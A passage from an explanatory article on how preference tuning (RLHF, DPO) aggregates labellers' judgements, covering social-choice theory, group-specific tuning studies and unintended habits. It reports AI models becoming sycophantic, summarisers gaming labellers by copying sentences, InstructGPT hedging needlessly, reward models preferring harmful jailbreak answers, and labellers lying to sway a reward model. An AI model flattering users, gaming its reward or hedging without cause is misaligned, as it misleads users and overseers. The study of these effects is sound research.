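| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 68% | 99% |

Near the tipping point, a small change in the mix of labellers makes a large difference to the tuned model. Raising group 1's share from 40 to 50 per cent shifts the labels by seven percentage points and the model's output by 57.

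The size of the effect depends on β and on the original model. With β = 1, the tuned model would write A 62 per cent of the time. If the original model swore in one answer in a hundred, tuning with β = 0.1 would raise this to about 57 per cent instead of 99. Real training may also stop before the optimum. DPO shares RLHF's objective, so the same amplification applies to it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats tuning as a form of voting, calls this narrowing "preference collapse". This collapse may help explain why the models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested consistently gave one recommendation when people were evenly split. But with an exactly even split, the formula predicts no change, so the consistency would have to come from the original models or from labellers who leaned one way.

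### A voting rule hidden in the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks completions by a voting rule called Borda count. A completion's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to the other completions. When there are only two completions, the model ranks first whichever one most labels favour, but with three or more it can rank the majority's choice second.

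The proof extends the calculation for A and B. Training adjusts each completion's reward until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A completion with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the same set of opponents, so the rewards must rank the completions in the same order as their actual win rates.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours, which can stand for three completions. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Each row of the table shows how many of the five prefer that colour to each of the others.

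| | Over red | Over blue | Over green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins the most comparisons overall, because everybody prefers it to green. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these 15 comparisons gives rewards of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The reward model predicts that people will choose red over blue 58 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent choose blue. If a language model starts out equally likely to produce each colour, tuning it on these rewards with β = 0.1 would make it produce red about 95 per cent of the time.

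Red wins only because green is included; without green, blue would beat red by three to two. If the language model had written two nearly identical versions of green, red's advantage would grow to 12 against 9. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce clones constantly, since one answer can be phrased in many ways. Which completions are sampled can therefore change the ranking even when labellers' preferences stay the same. One proposed correction gives less weight to completions that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

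Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. The three who favour blue could claim to prefer green to red. Red would then have 4 wins, green 5 and blue 6, so blue would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers could influence a reward model this way, although a paid labeller who sees a few completions at a time would struggle to work out which lie would help.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each completion any reward. It applies most directly to datasets that rank more than two completions per prompt, such as InstructGPT's, but many datasets contain only two.

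Red may still be a reasonable answer, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. Borda count favours completions that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly suggests that when language models feel like "the safe average", this is partly due to the loss rather than deliberate safety training.

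### What one reward model can guarantee

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, is that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of basic fairness conditions all at once. Every method of combining labels therefore fails at least one of these conditions, and researchers working on reward models study which ones each method fails.

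One common requirement is that a completion which beats every other by majority vote, called a Condorcet winner, should come first. Blue is the Condorcet winner in the example above, but the reward model ranks it second. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this failure can carry over to the tuned model, which, if optimised without limit, may always produce a completion that loses to the Condorcet winner.

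In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it breaks such basic rules. They attribute its success to developers usually collecting only one label per pair. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label and one completion wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks that completion first.

A reward model can meet this guarantee and still disagree with most labellers, because the "majority" for each pair is a single person. In the pool with 60 per cent from group 1, a randomly chosen labeller has a 38 per cent chance of preferring the polite answer. If the pair's only labeller chooses that answer, then by the theorem a reward model trained on consistent labels will score it higher, even though most labellers would have chosen the other one.

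Xiao and colleagues also show that taking a majority vote on each pair before training restores the majority's choice. The reward model then ranks completions by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two votes, red one and green none, so blue comes first. But the vote discards the minority's labels on each pair, so a majority of 51 per cent counts as much as one of 99 per cent.

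Sometimes no completion is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Suppose a third of labellers rank three completions A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single reward cannot represent this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward, which suggests that labellers are indifferent, even though two thirds of them prefer the same completion in each pair.

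Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that, even with three labellers, a circle somewhere among the completions becomes almost certain as the number of completions grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes from the same work that learning a single reward is statistically fragile when preferences can take any form. The practical effect is less clear. A circle among three nearly equal answers does little damage, and people's preferences about completions may be much more alike than those a general theorem has to cover.

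A reward model can even contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved this for reward models that score a completion by adding up weighted features, and a 2026 paper by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more complex reward models. Halpern and colleagues explain that this can happen because the same weights must fit all the comparisons. Suppose everybody prefers a long, kind answer to a short, rude one, but short answers win most of the other comparisons. The reward model may then favour short answers so strongly that it scores the rude one higher. The proofs don't establish how often such cases occur.

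Gölz and colleagues ask the more practical question of how satisfied users are on average. They assume that each user values every completion between 0 and 1 and, of two completions, is more likely to choose the one they value more. A "sharpness" setting controls how reliably they do so. At a sharpness of 5, someone who values one completion at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

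A training method's distortion is the ratio of the best average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method delivers in the worst case. If each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 at a sharpness of 5, so for some populations users get only about two fifths of the value they could have had. No loss function can avoid this, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about how much people care.

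RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its worst-case distortion at high sharpness is at least about twice the minimum. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially as sharpness increases. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum at high sharpness in both settings. It trains the policy to produce completions that people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy, rather than to maximise a single reward. When preferences form a circle, it can mix the three completions instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

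A 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, is more favourable to RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, from the earlier study) attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the completions people compared and those the original model tends to write. When the two match and training limits extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This is another reason to prefer on-policy comparisons, especially when users are divided.

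A model can do well on average and still leave a minority dissatisfied. In the pool where 62 per cent of labels favour completion A over B, a model trained by Nash learning without a penalty would produce A every time if those were the only two options. In the colour example, it would always produce blue, which two people out of five like least.

### Is averaging a fair compromise?

A developer might defend averaging by saying that people will always disagree, and an average at least gives everyone's label the same weight. This is a good defence when the disagreement is mostly error. If all labellers would choose the more accurate summary after reading carefully, pooling their answers cancels out many of their mistakes. Averaging also makes sense when a system has to choose one action and nobody minds much which one it chooses, as with the length of a greeting.

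Siding with the majority can also be fair when people really do want different things. Suppose preferences are symmetrical, so that for every person who values a completion more than average, somebody else values it less than average by the same amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the completion the majority chooses then also has the higher average value, so the majority doesn't gain a little while everyone else loses a lot.

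Objections to toxic text often don't fit this pattern. Suppose completion A mocks the landlord's religion instead of swearing. Seventy per cent of labellers find it slightly funnier than the polite answer, which they would score at 0, and give it a value of 1. The other 30 per cent, some of whom belong to that religion, value it at −10. The average value is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

On average, people would be much better off with the polite answer, but the mocking answer wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and so receives the higher reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller with a mild preference of 1 for the mocking answer chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and one who strongly objects to it almost never does. This example adapts an abstract one in Aouad and colleagues' paper, which doesn't involve toxic text.

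If the objectors valued the mocking answer at −1,000, it would still win 51 per cent of comparisons, because a labeller can reject a completion only once in each comparison, whether it annoys or humiliates them. The result also gets worse as objectors become rarer. If they supply 20 per cent of the labels, the mocking answer wins 58 per cent of comparisons. Tuning with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds would then produce it about 97 per cent of the time, even though its average value is still negative, at −1.2.

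Aouad and colleagues found a related problem with the standard loss. Under simplifying assumptions, it weights each labeller's preferences by how unpredictable their choices are, so those who choose most consistently have the least influence relative to the strength of their views. The swearing example shows something similar. If group 1 supplies 40 per cent of the labels, the weighted average of the two groups' separate leads is 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39, or about 0.05 in favour of A, but the pooled reward puts A behind by 0.08.

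These calculations assume that a consistent choice indicates a strong preference, which is doubtful. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over one with it, but few people will be upset by the mistake. Labels alone therefore don't show whether people slightly prefer one answer or seriously object to the other.

An experiment with real comparisons shows how pooling them can weaken objections to harmful text. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one.

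| Comparisons used for training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with labellers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Half of the combined data came from people whose task was to reject harmful answers, but the resulting model still scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers attribute this to pooling the two criteria, since harmful answers often look more helpful than refusals. The labellers disagreed because they had different instructions, not different values, but the reward model had no information about which instructions each label followed. The model trained only on harmlessness data isn't a satisfactory alternative, because it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

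Giving strong feelings more weight risks catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against. If a few labellers strongly wanted text that demeans their neighbours, a rule that maximised average value could train the model to produce it. A developer who wants to protect the religious minority from mockery, without also satisfying the people who most want to mock it, has to judge which objections deserve extra weight and can't rely on intensity alone.

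Even people who agree that everyone's interests count equally may disagree about what is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare a completion worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first. One anonymous comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to make that choice, because a 50–50 split can come from a population that is indifferent between two completions or from one divided into two strongly opposed camps.

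Matching the population's overall split doesn't make a model fair to each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall figure of 50 per cent. In the swearing example, a model tuned with β = 1 would give the swearing answer 62 per cent of the time, exactly matching the pool, but group 2 would get that answer 62 per cent of the time even though its members choose it only 20 per cent of the time.

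## Does the tuned model take on its labellers' preferences?

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT suggest that a tuned model can suit people other than its own labellers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the second group of labellers, whom OpenAI had hired without a screening test and who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had trained it. The training labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85 per cent of direct comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

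Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the left-out labellers' choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers whose choices were used in training. The researchers conclude that InstructGPT is not simply overfitting to the preferences of its training labellers.

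These tests provide little evidence about people who differ more from the training labellers, because the unscreened labellers came from the same two suppliers, Upwork and Scale AI, and all five groups in the reward-model test belonged to OpenAI's own team.

GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, because it often failed to follow the instruction in the prompt. Someone who likes blunt advice and someone who likes gentle advice will both prefer either kind to text that doesn't answer the question. So InstructGPT could have fully learned its labellers' preferences, and almost any group of judges could still have preferred it to GPT-3.

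The reward-model test has a harder rival, since it compares labellers with one another, but its average could hide a large disagreement about a few subjects. Suppose the left-out labellers share the others' preferences on most prompts and have the opposite preferences on a fraction f of them. On those prompts, a reward model that would otherwise be right 72.4 per cent of the time is right only 27.6 per cent of the time, so

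overall accuracy = 72.4 − 44.8 × f

About 7 per cent of the training prompts had sensitive content. If the left-out labellers had the opposite of the usual preferences on those prompts and the usual preferences on the rest, accuracy would fall to 69.3 per cent, close to the 69.6 per cent that the researchers found. The drop of three points is therefore compatible with complete disagreement about the subjects where labellers' values matter most, though it may well have had a different cause, such as small differences spread over all subjects. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on prompts about which people disagree.

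### Tuning separate models on separate groups

A more direct test is to tune copies of the same model on different people's judgements and compare the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 Prolific participants from the United States and Germany.

All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The researchers took responses from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering so that participants would see a wide range of good and bad text. They sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality. German participants saw machine translations checked by a native speaker.

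Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each response, producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

One prompt asked why women are "such a pain in the ass". The model replied that women are a blessing and described them as caring, compassionate and nurturing. A reader could find this reply warm, stereotyped, or both. Of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 33.5 per cent as stereotypically biased and 20.8 per cent as toxic. Raters disagreed about the same response in 85 per cent of cases.

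Some of this disagreement was between groups of participants. Ali and colleagues compared each group with a reference group, using a regression that adjusted for participants' other traits. They report that men rated responses as "18% less toxic" than women did, but the figure refers to odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and an odds ratio of 0.82 means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. The last column below shows what each odds ratio would mean if 40 per cent of the reference group agreed with the description.

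| Group and reference group | Description of the response | Odds ratio | Agreement, if 40% of the reference group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 46% |
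| Black participants, compared with white | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so no group had a single view for a model to learn. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

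The researchers then used DPO to tune separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They built the pairs from the ratings, with the better-rated response as the chosen completion, because participants had never chosen between two completions. They repeated the experiment with seven models of between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions.

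GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each response from the tuned models a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

| Models compared | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on liberals, minus tuned on conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Tuned on white participants, minus tuned on Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
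| Tuned on women, minus tuned on men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality that the labellers had rated. For example, the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. Tuning on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between the models tuned on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was 0.049, more than half as large. These comparisons are rough because the group datasets were smaller than the full one.

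### Why would stricter raters produce a different model?

Models tuned on the ratings of stricter groups scored better. Liberals rated the responses as less emotionally aware than conservatives did, and the models tuned on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and the models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic. A natural explanation is that strict raters train a model to meet a higher standard.

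But strictness alone shouldn't have this effect, because DPO learns only from which of two responses was rated higher. Suppose Anna rates three responses 5, 4 and 2 for emotional awareness, while Ben rates them 4, 3 and 1. Ben is stricter, but both put the responses in the same order and so produce the same pairs. Their models would differ only if they ordered some responses differently, or if one of them gave more equal ratings, leaving fewer usable pairs.

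A gap could also appear if conservatives rated emotional awareness less consistently than liberals did, because a model would learn less from their ratings even if both groups had the same idea of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute the shifts to fundamental differences in how groups judge harm and emotional quality, but their experiment does not rule out this simpler explanation.

It is also unclear whether the results would hold for other members of the same groups. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five responses, so they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The researchers pooled results from seven models, which shows that the differences did not depend on one unusual model, but for each group, all seven learned from the same people's ratings. Tuning models on two random halves of the participants would have shown how much models differ when their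 raters are not divided by group.

GPT-4o-mini is also a tuned model, so its scores reflect the preferences in its training data. In a check on 50 responses, it agreed with two human experts 85 per cent of the time. Random mistakes would affect both models in a comparison and mostly cancel out. But if GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as liberals do than as conservatives do, it would give the liberal models higher scores even if conservatives would find their own models more considerate. The researchers did not ask each group to compare the models. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that changing the raters changed the model, but it does not show that people prefer the model tuned on their own group's ratings.

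### How the researchers combined the ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied how they used the toxicity ratings while keeping the participants the same. All the methods in the table made the models less toxic than before tuning.

| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
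| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The differences between these methods are mostly larger than the difference between tuning on women's ratings and tuning on men's. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that removing it makes a model less safe.

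The amount of data may partly explain this result. Raters disagreed on 85 per cent of responses, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761, while keeping every rating gives about three for each response. The poor result for full agreement therefore doesn't show that agreed ratings are worse than disputed ones.

Averaging is better evidence for the researchers' view. Like majority voting, it leaves one rating per response, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229 instead of 0.158. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity, the majority's rating is 1, the same as for a response that all three rated 1. The average is 2, so the response with one objection ranks below the response with none. Averaging therefore lets a minority's objection affect the ranking DPO learns from.

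Tuning on finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. The reduction was 0.242 with the original five-point ratings, 0.225 when the researchers merged the answers into three categories, and 0.198 when they reduced them to two and dropped neutral answers. Because the researchers converted existing ratings, the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if the survey had offered only two options.

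When the researchers tuned for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several completions for each prompt against one another, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. GRPO used the participants' ratings as numerical rewards instead of as pairs, so the same judgements had very different effects depending on the training method.

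Models tuned only on toxicity ratings also improved in emotional awareness. They gained 0.068, not significantly less than the 0.083 gained by models tuned on emotional awareness ratings. A developer who asks labellers to penalise rudeness may therefore also get a model that pays more attention to users' feelings, or at least one that GPT-4o-mini rates as doing so.

### Tuning models on the opinions of 13 groups

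In a larger experiment, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) measured whether tuned models adopt a group's opinions, and what else changes when they do. It used American survey answers from the Pew Research Center and divided respondents into 13 groups by party, gender, education, income and marital status.

A language model rewrote each survey question as a message a user might send to a chatbot, and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In each group's dataset, the chosen completion supported the group's most common answer and the rejected completion supported a different one. One question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often said yes and Republicans most often said no, so their datasets contained the same two kinds of reply with the "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped.

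The dataset uses each group's most common poll answers rather than labellers' comparisons of completions, so it leaves out everyone in the group who answered differently. The experiment is therefore a cleaner test of whether a model can absorb a group's opinions than one using ordinary preference data, but it is less realistic.

Zhao and colleagues adapted four models, each with between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to each group in three ways, producing 156 versions. They described the group in the model's instructions, trained the model to imitate the chosen replies, or trained it on the pairs with DPO. They then tested each version on 265 questions kept out of training, checking whether the reply to which it gave the highest probability supported the group's most common answer.

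On average, this match rose from about 40 per cent before tuning to 47 per cent with DPO. It reached 45 per cent with imitation and only 41 per cent with a description of the group. Some groups gained much more than others. The table gives averages over the four models for the groups with the clearest differences.

| Group | Match before tuning | Match after DPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
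| Democrats | 40% | 53% | 13 |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% | 7 |
| Women | 39% | 48% | 9 |
| Men | 41% | 44% | 3 |
| Never married | 40% | 49% | 9 |
| Married or living with a partner | 40% | 45% | 5 |

Within each pair of groups, Zhao and colleagues used the same questions and the same number of training pairs. A developer who collects equal amounts of data from Democrats and Republicans may therefore still get models that represent one group better than the other. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the opinions that models express before this tuning, but did not test them.

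Tuning might also improve a model's match with a group by making it favour generally popular answers. To check this, the researchers looked at questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. Models tuned with DPO on a group's opinions gave that group's most common answer 40.6 per cent of the time. Models tuned on another group's opinions, such as Republicans' instead of Democrats', gave it 28.0 per cent of the time, slightly less than the original models' 29.1 per cent. The gap was widest for political parties. This is stronger evidence than the average gain that models learn a group's own opinions, since a general drift towards popular answers would have raised both figures.

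The tuned models still often answered differently from their groups. Even the models tuned on Democrats' answers missed the most common Democratic answer almost half the time. The tuned models may also have learned to argue for a group's positions without learning how the group weighs one consideration against another, which the survey answers don't record.

### Side effects on other subjects

Zhao and colleagues then looked for changes in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. They used seven measures on topics the survey did not cover. The test prompts did not mention the group whose opinions the model had learned.

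For three measures, the models responded to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each kind of group, such as political parties, the researchers chose 200 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for how much they affirmed the writer, accepted the writer's account, and avoided a plain judgement. The other four measures used factual questions. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

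With DPO, models tuned on Democrats' opinions affirmed users more than those tuned on Republicans' opinions, scoring 2.93 on average against 2.66. But after a user challenged them, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one on only about 10 per cent of questions, compared with 13 per cent for the Republican-tuned models. The Democrat-tuned models were therefore more sycophantic on the first measure and less on the second.

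Two models' replies to a post about a family emergency suggest how survey opinions could affect a model's advice. The poster had left work for five hours when his 92-year-old grandmother went into hospital, and later cut short his lunch break after his supervisor accused him of taking advantage. One Democratic-tuned model told him he was not the bad guy and blamed the employer's staffing. The Republican-tuned version emphasised workplace policy and suggested he might have handled things better. The researchers searched both training sets for the reply most similar to the post and found the question about reducing working hours, with opposite answers chosen in the two sets.

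The search doesn't prove that this question produced either response, but it makes simple flattery a less likely explanation, because the models' responses seem to reflect different views about work and family in a case the survey didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that their affirmation scores partly measure a model's judgement of the situation. A group's opinions on one subject can therefore affect a model's advice on another, which a test of opinions alone would miss.

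Differences between groups explained more of the variation in side effects than chance would on only three of the seven measures: how much the model affirmed the author, how often it abandoned a correct answer when challenged, and how much accuracy it lost. On the other four, including how plainly it gave its judgement, the original model mattered more than the group.

Models trained to imitate the chosen replies became more direct in all 52 combinations of model and group, by more than a full point on the five-point scale. The researchers had asked for replies that took a clear stand, so these models probably copied the style along with the opinion. DPO changed directness much less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's comparison with the frozen original model limits such changes. Another likely reason is that the two replies in each pair were equally direct, so directness did not distinguish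 the chosen reply from the rejected one.

The researchers trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much its results would vary between training runs. The differences between parties in how closely the models matched their opinions appeared in all four original models, which makes an accident of training less likely. However, the models were small, and all the survey respondents lived in the United States.

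### Habits that nobody chose

A model trained on comparisons can learn any feature that tends to distinguish chosen completions from rejected ones, whether or not labellers meant to reward it. For example, if labellers want accurate summaries and the accurate ones usually contain sentences copied from the article, the model may learn to copy, because the comparisons don't show which of the two features labellers were choosing for.

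The best-documented example is Ziegler and colleagues' summariser, which learned to copy whole sentences. After tuning on 60,000 comparisons, it copied 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries straight from the post, and 98 per cent of those in its news summaries straight from the article. The next table shows how often different systems began a summary with the first three words of the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate.

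| How the researchers trained the model | Copied opening, Reddit | Copied opening, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning for summaries | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Comparisons only | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitating human summaries | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then comparisons | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

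The original model copied only occasionally, but the text it copied was accurate, so labellers had a good reason to choose it. If this explanation is right, tuning strengthened the easiest way of avoiding mistakes. The other models paraphrased more and made more errors, such as swapping people's names.

Accuracy doesn't explain everything the labellers preferred. They chose the first three sentences of the source, copied verbatim, over human-written summaries 97 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 89 per cent for news articles. They also preferred the copied sentences to the tuned model's summaries, by 55 to 45 per cent and 60 to 40 per cent. This fits the researchers' suspicion that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a shortcut.

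How much the model copied depended on what it tended to write before labellers judged it, as well as on what they rewarded. When Ziegler and colleagues first trained a model to imitate human summaries and then trained it on comparisons, it copied only 6 per cent of its sentences for Reddit posts and 30 per cent for news. Labellers preferred the summariser that copied more, by 80 to 20 per cent for Reddit posts and 74 to 26 per cent for news.

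Asking the same labellers to evaluate the result could not have exposed the problem, because labellers who reward copying during training will also reward it in the final test. A high score then shows only that the model has learned what they reward. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. The same caution applies to InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate against GPT-3, although the unscreened labellers provide a partial check.

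Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. This may be because the instructions encouraged labellers to reward humility. If a user asks whether water is wet, an answer that sets out several points of view looks humbler than "yes", and a labeller who applies the instruction too widely will choose it. The tuned model then learns to hedge even when little is uncertain.

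Results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, are consistent with this explanation. When the researchers told models to say "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident false ones, and GPT-3 was worse at this. The researchers did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the instruction about humility, so its contribution is a guess. Labellers may also have preferred long answers for other reasons, as the participants in PRISM did.

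Vocabulary is harder to trace to labellers. Chatbots' frequent use of words such as "delve" might come from labellers who use these words themselves, from labellers who think they sound intelligent, or from example answers that the model learned to imitate before anyone compared its completions. Labellers may also have chosen answers for their thoroughness without noticing these words in them.

Counting uses of "delve" after each stage of training would narrow down these possibilities, just as Ziegler and colleagues' counts of copied openings separate the effects of imitation and comparisons. If the word becomes common only after tuning on comparisons, pretraining alone is an unlikely explanation. But the count would not show whether labellers liked the word or something that usually came with it. To find out, researchers would need to show labellers two versions of a completion that differ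 only in whether they use "delve", such as "let's delve into the causes" and "let's look at the causes". They would also need to recruit people similar to the original labellers, because readers elsewhere might react to the word differently.

### How fully a criterion enters the reward

Labellers' choices can also teach a model details of a criterion that its wording leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on labellers' choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story, and another on scores from a program that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the first model's continuations 77 per cent of the time. Cheerful fiction has little in common with positive product reviews, so the labellers' choices probably contained information about it that the review scores lacked. However, the labellers who compared the two models came from the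 same workforce as those who provided the training choices, so the result may also reflect shared tastes.

A programming error in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs reversed the sign of the reward r, giving a rare view of what a reward model has learned to score low. With the error, tuning multiplies a completion's original probability by exp(−r ÷ β) instead of exp(r ÷ β), so it favours the completions with the lowest rewards.

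The reversed model wrote sexually explicit text rather than sad text, even though the labellers' main instruction was to choose happy text. The reward model had evidently learned the additional rule against explicit text, and probably gave such text even lower scores than sad text. This rule determined what the model wrote when the reward was reversed, although it took up only a small part of the instructions.

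The researchers might not have noticed how strong this rule was if the run had gone as planned. As a policy learns to write high-scoring text, it produces less and less of the kinds of text the reward model scores lowest, so its output gives little indication of what they are.

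## How much of a model's slant comes from labellers, and how much from pretraining or instructions?

A model's slant is a consistent tendency to favour one opinion or value over others. If a chatbot keeps recommending university over an apprenticeship, its labellers may have preferred that advice, but other causes could have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues write in the InstructGPT paper, in a section called "Who are we aligning to?", that a tuned model's behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training data, the data used for tuning, and the tuning method. The tuning data depends on the labellers, the researchers who instruct them and settle unclear cases, and the customers who supply prompts.

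The table applies these causes to the invented example about university.

| Possible cause | How it could make the model favour university |
|---|---|
| Labellers | Most have degrees and choose the advice that worked for them |
| Researchers | Their instructions tell labellers to reward ambitious advice |
| Customers | Most career questions come from pupils with high marks, so labellers rarely see a case that suits an apprenticeship |
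| Base model | It learned from web pages written mostly by graduates |
| Tuning method | It turns a modest majority among labellers into near-unanimous advice |

Ouyang and colleagues add that customers may not want what their own users want. A company might prefer an assistant that keeps people on its site as long as possible. Labellers could not see where a completion would appear. The company that runs a chatbot also usually gives it written instructions before each conversation, and these can create a slant without further training. Tests of a finished chatbot measure the combined effect of all these causes.

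### Comparing a model with social groups

Researchers often look for a slant by giving a model questions from an opinion poll, which shows how each group's answers were distributed. They estimate the model's distribution by asking it each question many times, or by reading the probability it gives to each answer. They then measure how far the model's distribution is from each group's.

For answers with a natural order, such as "not at all" to "very", a common measure is the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest average number of steps by which one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. With N possible answers, W is at most N − 1, so researchers can convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

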